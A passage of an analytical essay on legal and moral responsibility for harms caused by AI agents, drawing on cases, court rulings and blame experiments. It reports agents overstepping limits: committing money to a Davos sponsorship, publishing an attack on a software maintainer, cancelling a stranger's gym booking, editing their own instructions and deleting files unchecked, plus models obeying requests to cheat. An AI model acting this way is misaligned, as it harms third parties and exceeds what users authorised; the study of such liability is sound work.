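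Under the rule on frolics, an employer is still liable when a delivery driver makes a short detour for coffee, but not when the driver abandons the round to visit a friend in another town. Yao's example of drift is a companion chatbot that gradually encourages self-harm without the user asking it to. The example is based on allegations in lawsuits against Character Technologies. These are only comparisons, because an AI agent cannot legally be a contractor or an employee.

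To classify a step, a court would put four questions to the log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible, affecting a third party or creating a legal commitment?

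If the step was unauthorised but still served the goal, it counts as joint planning and the contractor comparison applies. If no chain connects it to the goal, or the agent pursued a new final aim that the user never saw, it counts as drift. The fourth answer does not affect the classification, but a "yes" means the agent should have asked first.

### The sponsorship and the attack on a maintainer

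The coding agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh is a harder case than Davos. Its operator, who was both user and deployer, later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, propose the fixes to the projects concerned and blog often about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

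| Question | Davos sponsorship | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Human goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, fixing software and blogging about it |
| Connected to the goal? | Yes, sponsorship was a way in | Arguable: pressure to accept the code, or retaliation |
| Within permissions? | Messages, yes; spending, apparently not | Publishing, yes; nobody mentioned attacking people |
| High-risk step without confirmation? | Yes | Yes |

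Yao treats the sponsorship as a bad way to pursue an authorised goal. The developer, tool provider or deployer may therefore be liable if the agent could commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments.

The exact wording of Heyneman's request matters. The New York Times reported that the agent went against his original instructions. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the product Heyneman used, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither report quotes the prompt. If Heyneman told the agent to spend nothing, it exceeded an express limit, but if he told it to do whatever it takes, the supplier has a much better defence. Lee also told the Times that a bot may draft any number of emails but should check with the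 user before sending one. That precaution would have stopped the sponsorship, and a court would want to know whether Tasklet had switched it on by default.

In the Shambaugh case, Yao treats setting the agent to work as joint planning, writing the attack as a move towards drift, and publishing it without review as raising the question of missing safeguards again. The second classification is doubtful because Shambaugh himself describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it a means to the operator's goal, though a nasty one.

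The agent's standing instructions included "Don't stand down" and a direction to "call things out". The agent could edit that file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are one victim's estimates, but he gives detailed evidence for each. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

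The operator looks careless even in the most favourable version of events. They had told the agent not to ask, and when it reported the hostile reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh does not mention any claim or compensation, and the operator remains anonymous.

### Do vague orders let users escape?

If a user is like someone who hires a contractor, a user who specifies less has less control and is therefore less responsible for the result. Someone who writes "get me into Davos, I don't care how" would then seem to be less responsible than someone who gives careful directions.

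The comparison between an agent and a roofer also looks doubtful because American courts ask whether the employer had the right to control the work, not only whether they used that right. A user can usually stop an agent, rewrite its instructions and read every step, which is more control than most employers have over their staff. That would make the agent look more like an employee than an independent contractor.

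Yao's best defence is that hiring a contractor has never fully protected a client from liability. A client can be liable for choosing an obviously unsuitable contractor or for ordering dangerous work without precautions. Similarly, giving a vague order can be careless if the task is risky, and Yao accepts that a user who knowingly grants sweeping powers should bear part of the loss. Users who run their own agents would also be liable as deployers. The right to control an agent matters little when it commits to a payment while the user is asleep.

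This mostly answers the objection. The users who still escape responsibility are those who gave an ordinary request to a product with unsafe default settings, and they probably should. But this defence relies mostly on ordinary negligence. The control test helps show why a user should not be automatically responsible for every step, and it is much less useful for deciding how careful a particular user should have been.

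### Can drift be told apart from a bad choice of means?

Almost any harmful step can serve some goal if one describes the goal broadly enough. For example, removing a stranger from a waiting list was a means of getting Bird into his class. Yao's second question also allows for "declared subgoals", which come from the model's own account of its plan. An agent that always writes a plausible justification would therefore never appear to drift, no matter how far it had drifted.

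In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise the deeper objection that human and AI contributions become too entangled to separate reliably, because the user and the agent adapt to each other. In tort, they would replace much of the inquiry into causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes, but only where the origin of a step remains unclear after reasonable record-keeping. With a good log, their argument would therefore not apply to many cases, including Davos, where the user made one request and went to bed.

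The practical problem also has a reasonable answer. Courts have drawn a rough line between detours and frolics since *Joel v Morison* (1834), treating the difference as a matter of degree. Investigators can also rely on tool calls instead of the model's explanations, and can sometimes replay the run to test whether the harmful step served the task. For example, they could change the record so that another maintainer accepted the code just after Shambaugh rejected it. If the agent still published the attack in most replays, the attack was not a means of getting the code accepted. This test needs the original models and settings, which an operator who switched between providers may be unable to supply.

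Some steps will remain unclassifiable, which matters under Yao's scheme because drift releases the user entirely. Applied strictly, the rule could release the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh because the agent had strayed so far without supervision. Yao avoids this by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. It would be simpler to drop the automatic release and ask in every case whether the user had been careless. Drift would then count as evidence against the developer without excusing anyone else.

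### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao turns the framework into a standard of care for developers, with four requirements:

- **Confirmation gates.** Before a high-risk action, the agent describes it and gets the user's approval.
- **Visible uncertainty.** Recommendations come with sources, confidence estimates and warnings about gaps in the system's knowledge.
- **Checks during the run.** The agent periodically confirms that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by renewing permissions or stopping after a set number of tool calls.
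- **Tamper-evident logs.** The record covers prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions, and a court may hold its absence against whoever controlled the logging.

Coding agents already have some of these features. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for approval before running commands or using the network. As Yao points out, technical risk triggers these requests, so a legally serious step such as publishing an accusation may go ahead without one.

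The standard's main attraction is that an expert could check for the four features without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. But a feature can be present and still fail to protect the user. The software that paid the plumber had a confirmation gate, which accepted approval for £480 as approval for £4,800. A court would therefore have to test whether each safeguard worked, which brings back some of the technical argument Yao hopes to avoid. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court outcomes or users' behaviour.

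### When a click counts as consent

A user's approval is good evidence that they authorised a step only if they saw the action the agent then took, including the amount, the recipient and any consequence that is hard to reverse, and had a real option to refuse. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to continue?" meets neither condition, because the user can't tell from it what the agent will do next.

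A user can still be bound by a click they did not think about. Contract law has long held people to documents they signed without reading, and a third party who receives a confirmed order cannot know how carefully the user read the screen. In a dispute between the user and the deployer, however, a court has more reason to ask whether the deployer designed the screen so that people would read it.

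Frequent approval requests make careful reading unlikely. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, each takes 20 seconds to check properly, and one in 500 is for a harmful step. The user would spend almost three hours over ten days to catch one harmful step. Many people would stop reading the requests, and the deployer could have predicted that.

There is little evidence on how users approve agents' actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved those too, so the figure does not show that users approved requests without reading them. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Those users were mostly writing code, where they can often undo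 a mistake, so the figures may not apply to people whose agents handle payments. Yao warns that users may become habituated to confirmation gates, but gives no figures and proposes controlled experiments to test this.

For now, a court could reasonably look at the approval history. If a user approved 200 requests in an hour, including the disputed payment after half a second, the click shows little about what they understood. The deployer should not be able to treat it as informed consent, particularly if it could have approved the harmless requests automatically and prompted the user only for the payment. If the user saw three clear prompts that day and spent a minute on the one for the step that caused the loss, their complaint is much weaker.

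### What an autonomous mode concedes

Many products let users turn the prompts off. Yao says this decision should be logged, because the user has knowingly relaxed their control. If the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it may increase the user's share of fault or support a defence that they accepted the risk. Whether it was informed depends partly on what the developer told the user, and Herbosch notes that warnings can rarely convey a complex system's risks in full. Choosing a setting labelled "work faster" would be very weak evidence that the user accepted the risk.

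Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets agents pay parking tickets and text his friends, told the Times that agents will make mistakes just as human employees do. A user with that attitude should bear the consequences of an agent's ordinary errors within the task, such as a clumsy message or a poor choice of restaurant, but has not necessarily accepted a five-figure contract. In Yao's view, permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing defamatory claims about someone, and a product that acts as if it does is still defective unless it gave specific warnings, limited the permission or checked again.

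The user also cannot waive anyone else's rights. Shambaugh never agreed to let an agent write about him unsupervised, so the operator's settings should not reduce his claim against the operator or a developer. The settings matter only when the operator and developer divide the loss between themselves.

One approval at setup is not enough for a long-running agent. OpenClaw, for example, can wake on a schedule and act across several messaging services for weeks, and the user may forget what they allowed. Permission for autonomous work should therefore expire after a set period or when the agent takes on a new kind of task. Even before that permission expires, the agent should need separate approval to spend money or publish claims about a named person.

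## Who deserves moral blame

A user can deserve blame for a step they never authorised. The operator of the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh apparently did not ask for it, but had barely supervised the agent. By contrast, someone who approves an invoice altered by a skilled fraudster has authorised the payment but may deserve no blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and either knew about the risk or were at fault for not knowing (culpable ignorance). A driver who never has the brakes checked cannot excuse a crash by saying he didn't know they had worn out.

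An agent can weaken both conditions for blame, because the user, the deployer and the developer can all truthfully say that they did not choose the harmful step and did not know it was coming. The user chooses the goal but not the steps, and may be asleep when the agent takes them. The deployer sets permissions without knowing what each customer will ask for. The developer trained the model months earlier and cannot predict what it will do on a particular website.

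In the Melbourne gym case, mild blame for Bird seems fair even though he probably did not foresee a cancellation. If the reported order of events is right, he asked his agent about moving up the waiting list after it had told him it could book him in beyond the gym's normal limit. This was a sign that the agent might not respect the gym's rules, and nobody can move to the top of a list without displacing someone else. A moment's thought would therefore have raised the possibility of a cancellation.

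### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that sometimes nobody deserves blame. It starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. We blame someone who burns down their house while using a candle, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

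A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings. Learning by trial and error also produces some errors even when the design is sound. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible. He thinks society cannot realistically give them up, so it faces a responsibility gap.

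This argument applies slightly differently to current agents. The model inside an agent does not normally change while the agent works, but the agent's behaviour is still hard to predict because its goals are open-ended and it reacts to whatever websites, documents and stored memories it encounters. For example, no manual could list everything an agent might do when asked to get someone a speaking slot at Davos.

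The argument's weak point is its focus on specific behaviour. A developer cannot predict which customer's agent will make a disastrous commitment, but may know from testing that one run in a thousand ends badly. That knowledge is enough to make the developer blameworthy for exposing people to an unreasonable risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

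### Replies to Matthias

The most common reply, which builds on that concession, is that people deserve blame for creating the risk. We blame a drunk driver even if he could no longer control the car when it crashed, because he chose to drink and drive. A deployer that gives an agent unlimited access to a bank account likewise deserves blame when the agent empties it. This reply works only if the earlier choice was a bad one. If a deployer tested its agent thoroughly, capped its spending and still suffered a freak failure, it did nothing wrong earlier that we could blame it for.

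Another reply relies on duties that people accept in advance. A ship's captain answers for a grounding that happens while they are asleep, because they accepted that duty with the job. Companies could likewise undertake to answer for whatever their agents do, which would give victims somebody who owes them an explanation and a remedy. But the captain may have done nothing wrong, so having a duty to answer for harm does not show that someone deserves blame for it. The reply also fits consumers poorly, since they have hardly accepted a serious duty by clicking through an agent's terms of service.

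Several parties may also share responsibility. In the plumber's case, the deployer's instruction to retry, the user's high payment limit and the software's weak approval check all contributed to the loss. Small failings can still deserve blame. But if each contribution was innocent, nobody is to blame for the combined result unless somebody had the job of checking how the contributions fitted together. That will often be the deployer, which chose the combination.

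Finally, one can accept that the gap is sometimes real and still think somebody should pay. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. This seems the right approach to an agent's freak failure. The victim should still be compensated, perhaps by the company that profits from the agent, but treating a careful company as a wrongdoer would be unfair.

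### Moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap leaves people with too little blame, but one person can also get too much. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it.

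In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators concluded that she was not watching the road because she was distracted, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. Uber settled with the victim's relatives, and the driver took most of the formal blame.

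Confirmation gates can also shift blame onto users, because whoever clicked "approve" becomes the person closest to the mistake, even if the screen gave them no way to spot it. The user whose screen showed "£480.00" could have refused the payment but had no reason to.

### Can the agent deserve blame?

There is a reasonable case that an AI agent can deserve moral blame. It chooses between ways of reaching a goal, can take account of reasons against an action, sometimes refuses on ethical grounds, and can respond when asked why it did something. We already blame companies, which have no feelings of their own, because they make decisions and could have decided differently.

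The case against blaming current agents seems stronger. Matthias cites the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment. Resentment makes most sense towards someone who can understand that they have wronged us. An agent can write an apology, but this is weak evidence that it understands or cares, because a model can produce the same words without doing either. The comparison with companies also fails, since a company contains people who can feel ashamed and change how they work, while an agent may retain nothing of the incident in its next run. It is also unclear whether we should blame the run that caused the harm, the configured agent or the model, which thousands of other agents may share.

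Blaming the agent is also convenient for the other parties involved. For example, a deployer that says its agent "went rogue" draws attention away from its own decision to give the agent so much access.

People can correct or withdraw an AI agent without deciding whether it deserves blame. A car maker recalls faulty brakes because they are likely to fail again, and a developer can retrain a model for the same reason. Some philosophers see blame as mainly a way to improve future behaviour. This view seems to leave out something important, because it makes both retraining a model and adjusting a thermostat look rather like blame.

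### How people divide blame in experiments

Many people blame AI systems, whether or not philosophers conclude that they should. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In most versions of the story used, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

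| Version of the story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a vague goal | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| Same, and developer skipped adequate safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| Same, and developer ignored a test result | 88 | 49 | 78 |

Participants blamed the user far more for ordering the crime than for giving a vague goal. When the story included a careless developer, the blame rating for the user who gave a vague goal fell from 50 to 36, even though in this version he also left the system unsupervised and went grocery shopping. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, and the user's rating fell to 28. A user's lawyer therefore has a reason to mention as many other parties and components as possible.

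People also judged humans more harshly than machines for the same act. When the roles were reversed and a human chose hacking in response to an AI system's vague request, the human was rated 94, compared with 74 for the AI system in the original story. All these results come from one extreme crime, and participants were told as fact that the AI system "took the initiative", which the parties in a real case would probably dispute.

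Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, used four less dramatic cases, including a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two cases each and divide the legal fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Legal fault is only an indirect measure of moral blame. About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". How much fault participants gave the system was at most weakly related to how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel, so that belief does not seem to explain much of the blame.

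The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people had each originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In their second answers, they differed in what they did with the AI system's 15%.

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
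| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more, deployer takes less | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, the victim or the user was given some of its share once it was taken off the list. That figure includes people who raised everyone else's share in proportion, as in the second row. Allowing for this reduces it to 27%, which is a better measure of blame shifting away from the deployer. Even 27% may be too high, because some people change their answers when asked a question twice, and no comparison group answered again with the AI system still on the list.

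### Cheating by setting a vague goal

The experiments described so far concern how observers judge a user. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined what users themselves do when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. The first two studies had 597 and 801 participants.

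About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their die rolls themselves. This fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, and to 50% when they chose example data to train it. About 15% were honest when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without having to state it.

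However, most users give agents written instructions, and the effect was much weaker with those. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. In a tax-reporting version, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human helpers 85.0%.

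The larger difference was in how often the helpers obeyed. Human helpers followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while four language models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice task. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents. The findings about people should stay relevant longer, although the sums were tiny and the dice game had no obvious victim.

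The second study repeated the main result with new participants who could choose whether to delegate. As of December 2026, no other team seems to have published a direct replication or challenge. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the result but does not test it. *Replication Report* confirms the calculations in a related experiment, in which AI-written advice encouraged people to lie. Because it reuses the original data, it cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way.

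Together with Carro and Lagnado's ratings, these results suggest that people have an incentive to leave goals vague, because vagueness can make it easier to request something dishonest and may also reduce the blame that follows. Carro and Lagnado's participants had some justification for blaming the vague user less, because the story did not suggest that this user wanted a crime. An investigator should therefore ask why an instruction was vague. In the dice game, lying was the only way to increase profit, so someone who set the dial to maximum profit deserves about as much blame as someone who ordered the lie. But someone who asks for a speaking slot has ordinary reasons to leave the details open.

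### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang suggest looking for evidence of people's intentions and carelessness in the AI system itself. Their framework, Operational Agency, does not treat the system as guilty. It uses three observable properties as evidence about the humans and companies behind it:

- **Goal-directedness**, such as what the developer rewarded during training, is evidence of intent.
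- **Predictive processing**, such as risk warnings in the system's logs, is evidence of what people could have foreseen.
- **Safety architecture**, such as filters and approval steps, is evidence of how much care they took.

An investigator draws a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, then marks each link between them as light, moderate or heavy according to how much it matters for culpability. In the main example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates sub-agents that copy protected material. The developer's link is heavy because the developer put speed ahead of legal compliance, ignored logged warnings and relied on a weak list of blocked sites. The user's link is light, particularly if the software never showed that it had created sub-agents.

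A malicious user who orders the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions bears heavy responsibility. The framework adds little to judging that user, because the order already proves intent. It is more useful for examining the developer, which may still be culpable for building a system that was so easy to misuse. Intent would be harder to prove if a user knew from earlier runs that the agent copied protected material, but typed the same innocent request as everyone else. Only evidence of what that user knew would then distinguish them from the others.

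The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh is a good test of how Mukherjee and Chang's framework handles a careless user, a case they do not work through. The operator's stated goal of fixing scientific software suggests a light link, but telling the agent not to ask and letting it publish posts the operator had not read suggests a heavier one. The operator had more warning after the attack than before it, because the agent reported the hostile reaction. A moderate link seems right for the post and a heavy one for leaving the agent running. This result is sensible, but the framework has no rule for combining the three properties, so another investigator could defend a different weight.

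Mukherjee and Chang are least convincing on foresight. They argue that developers cannot claim ignorance of risks described in their training data, but a large model's training data describes almost every known risk, so nearly any harm would be foreseeable. A specific warning in a log is much better evidence against a developer who could have read it, but not against a user who never saw it. Relying on such warnings would also add to the incentive to keep few records.

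## When the user or the deploying business is liable

Suppose a woman lets an agent run her heating while she is abroad. The agent turns the heating down to save money, the pipes freeze and burst, and water brings down the ceiling of the flat below. Her neighbour has no contract with her, so he would normally sue in negligence and have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

### The elements of negligence

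The same elements apply to a private user, a professional and a business that deploys an agent, but they cause trouble in different places.

| Element | Private user | Professional user | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Clear for injury and property damage, rare for financial loss | Owed to the client, usually including financial loss | As for private users, plus customers who rely on what it tells them |
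| Breach | Less care than a reasonable person would take | Less skill than a competent member of the profession | Less care than a reasonable business with the same test results |
| Causation | Would a careful user have prevented the harm? | Would a proper check have left the client better off? | Would a missing safeguard have prevented the harm? |
| Loss | Often small or purely financial | The client's lost claim, money or health | Can be large, because one fault may affect many people |

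The neighbour should easily show that the woman owed him a duty of care, because people must take reasonable care not to damage other people's property. If the agent had instead beaten him to the last cheap parking permit, he would have lost money without any damage to his property, and the woman would almost certainly owe him nothing. Private users mostly use agents for bookings, purchases and messages, so the lack of property damage will defeat many claims before a court considers how careless the user was.

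On breach, the woman would look careless if she had let the agent switch the boiler off when it only needed to adjust the temperature by a few degrees. She would look worse if she had dismissed two low-temperature alerts on her phone. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives similar examples of claimants being partly at fault. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, they include ignoring a system's instructions and warnings, and failing to intervene when errors first appear.

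Letting an agent publish something unread is also hard to defend, because reading it takes so little time. Suppose reading a post takes two minutes, worth about £1 of the user's time, and one post in 1,000 would cost somebody £20,000. The expected harm is £20 a post, so under the Learned Hand test the user should read it.

A claim against a careless user can still fail for lack of causation. If the pipes had already burst when the first alert arrived, ignoring it made no difference. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that when several people's carelessness combined to cause the damage, an English court may accept that each materially contributed to it, even if none was a but-for cause alone. The Taskforce would also accept expert experiments, such as simulations with different safeguards, as evidence of what would have happened.

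The woman might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between her conduct and the flood. The Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose actions do not usually break that chain even when they are deliberate. This comparison helps the neighbour answer her argument, but English parents are not automatically liable for what their children do, so he would still have to show that she supervised the agent badly.

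### Why foreseeability is hard to prove against users

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the workers should have foreseen that a child might get burned, so the boy won.

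With agents, the result depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. Every user could have foreseen every accident if "software makes mistakes" is enough, but hardly any user could have if the description has to be "the agent will cancel the booking of the customer at the head of the list". A description between the two seems fairer, and under it Bird could have foreseen that his agent might displace somebody.

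Users also have much less evidence of the risk than deployers. Suppose an agent fails badly in one of every 1,000 runs. Someone who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen a failure, while a deployer with a million runs would expect about 1,000. The deployer may therefore be careless to keep offering a product that its customers could reasonably trust.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that users cannot predict how their agents will act, since an agent may depart from its instructions because of an error, a flaw in its training or text planted by a stranger. Users often cannot predict a particular step, but the claim is too broad to serve as a general excuse. Krook also proposes making users answer for "common knowledge risks", which assumes that they can foresee some kinds of harm.

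What counts as common knowledge will change. A user who had never heard of agents exceeding their instructions had a better excuse in 2025 than after the publicity of 2026. Specific warnings should count for more than general publicity, and a warning on the approval screen should count for more than one in the terms of service.

The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer will be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Someone who runs an agent at home might count as a deployer, but the Taskforce also looks at the system's capabilities and how much supervision it should have had. A court could therefore expect less of a hobbyist than of a bank. In Whittaker's summary, an ordinary user who is careless is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

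### *Mata v Avianca* and professional users

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and another signed a brief that cited decisions the chatbot had invented. When the airline could not find the decisions, the lawyers filed purported copies, which also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

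Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected that the lawyers had not checked the citations and then stood by them after others questioned them. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that researches, writes and files a brief by itself, since the lawyer remains responsible for what reaches the court.

The penalty in *Mata*, however, was for misleading the court, not for negligence, and Mata received none of it. If he had sued his lawyers over the brief, he could easily have shown duty and breach but would have struggled to show that the false citations had caused him any loss. The judge dismissed his claim against the airline because he had brought it too late, and an accurate brief would probably not have saved it.

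The Taskforce's guidance for professionals is more directly about negligence. As Mandagere explains, a lawyer may fall short by:

- using a system without investigating or testing it
- not understanding how it works well enough to explain its benefits to the client
- hiding its use from the client
- giving it confidential material that it does not keep secure
- failing to review its output

Telling the client about the AI system does not excuse a lawyer's careless use of it. The system's good record does not fully excuse a failure to check citations either, because a lawyer can check one in a few minutes and a false one may do serious damage.

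Professionals may also be careless if they do not use AI. One of the Taskforce's examples is a solicitor who fails to suggest an AI tool for reviewing a very large set of documents. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* suggests that liability is most likely where the choice of tool could make a major difference, such as when a radiologist misses a cancer that software would have detected. That seems a sensible limit, and even then the claimant would have to prove that a competent colleague would have used the software.

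### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The best-known decision against a deployer involved Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave a customer wrong information. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page on the site stated the opposite, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

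In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

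*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) treats the Air Canada case as a potential precedent for a company's duty of care over its chatbots' performance. The case is a useful example but a weak precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada. The tribunal's reasoning also depends on a business giving information to a customer who relied on it. That reasoning would apply quite naturally to a shop's agent that promises a refund in a chat, but less so to an agent that deletes a stranger's files, because no one has relied on a statement. A private user whose agent gives a stranger wrong information would also have a better defence than Air Canada, since the user and the stranger have no commercial relationship that would create a duty.

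### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

In *26 O 869/26*, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered false statements about people who were not customers. Two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for a scam, the summary stated that there were signs of fraud. It associated the publishers with unrelated businesses, and the main source it cited did not mention them.

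On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had requested, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements, mainly because they organised and evaluated information in new words and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people do not normally escape liability for a false statement just because a reader could have disproved it. They also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims.

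The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggests. Under German law, a claimant can stop this kind of interference without proving fault. The court did not award damages or find Google negligent. It also did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal.

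A Berlin court took a different view four days later. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communications because users understand that the summaries draw on other websites. The case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly conflict. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that wider liability could lead companies to suppress too much. But the Berlin reasoning fits badly where the software adds an accusation that no website made.

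The Munich reasoning should extend to a company whose agent posts accusations on its behalf, because the company chose to offer the agent and can change how it works. Whether the reasoning would extend to a private user is less clear. The judges emphasised Google's control over the algorithms. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had no such control, but did write some of the agent's instructions and let it publish unsupervised. The ruling offers little guidance on payments, deletions and other harmful acts that are not statements.

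### How far the UK statement reaches agents

The Taskforce's position on false statements is similar to the outcome in *Moffatt*. An English court is likely to attribute a chatbot's statement to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The business has a better defence if it clearly labels the answers as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews them, but it might still be liable for implying that it had tested the tool properly. Whittaker reports that, in defamation, a business using AI to publish would probably count as a commercial publisher and could not rely on several common defences unless a human had reviewed the statement.

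The Taskforce also distinguishes between a person misusing AI and a system causing harm by itself. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals may misuse knives but is not generally liable when they do. A company is therefore unlikely to be liable for a criminal user's actions unless its system was obviously dangerous or it failed to stop misuse when it should have. The company is more exposed to liability when the system acts autonomously, because no criminal's independent decision comes between the company and the harm.

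This makes the statement more useful for agent cases than either chatbot decision, but less authoritative, because it predicts how judges will rule and does not bind them. The Taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. The statement also does not cover how AI systems form contracts, so it would not settle whether Heyneman had to pay for the Davos sponsorship. If nobody was careless and no contract or strict liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

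Elsewhere in the EU, claims against careless users and deployers depend mostly on national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

### Vicarious liability by analogy

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs does not cover AI agents, because they cannot commit a wrong in law. If a firm's AI agent causes harm and no human did anything wrong, the victim needs another legal basis for a claim.

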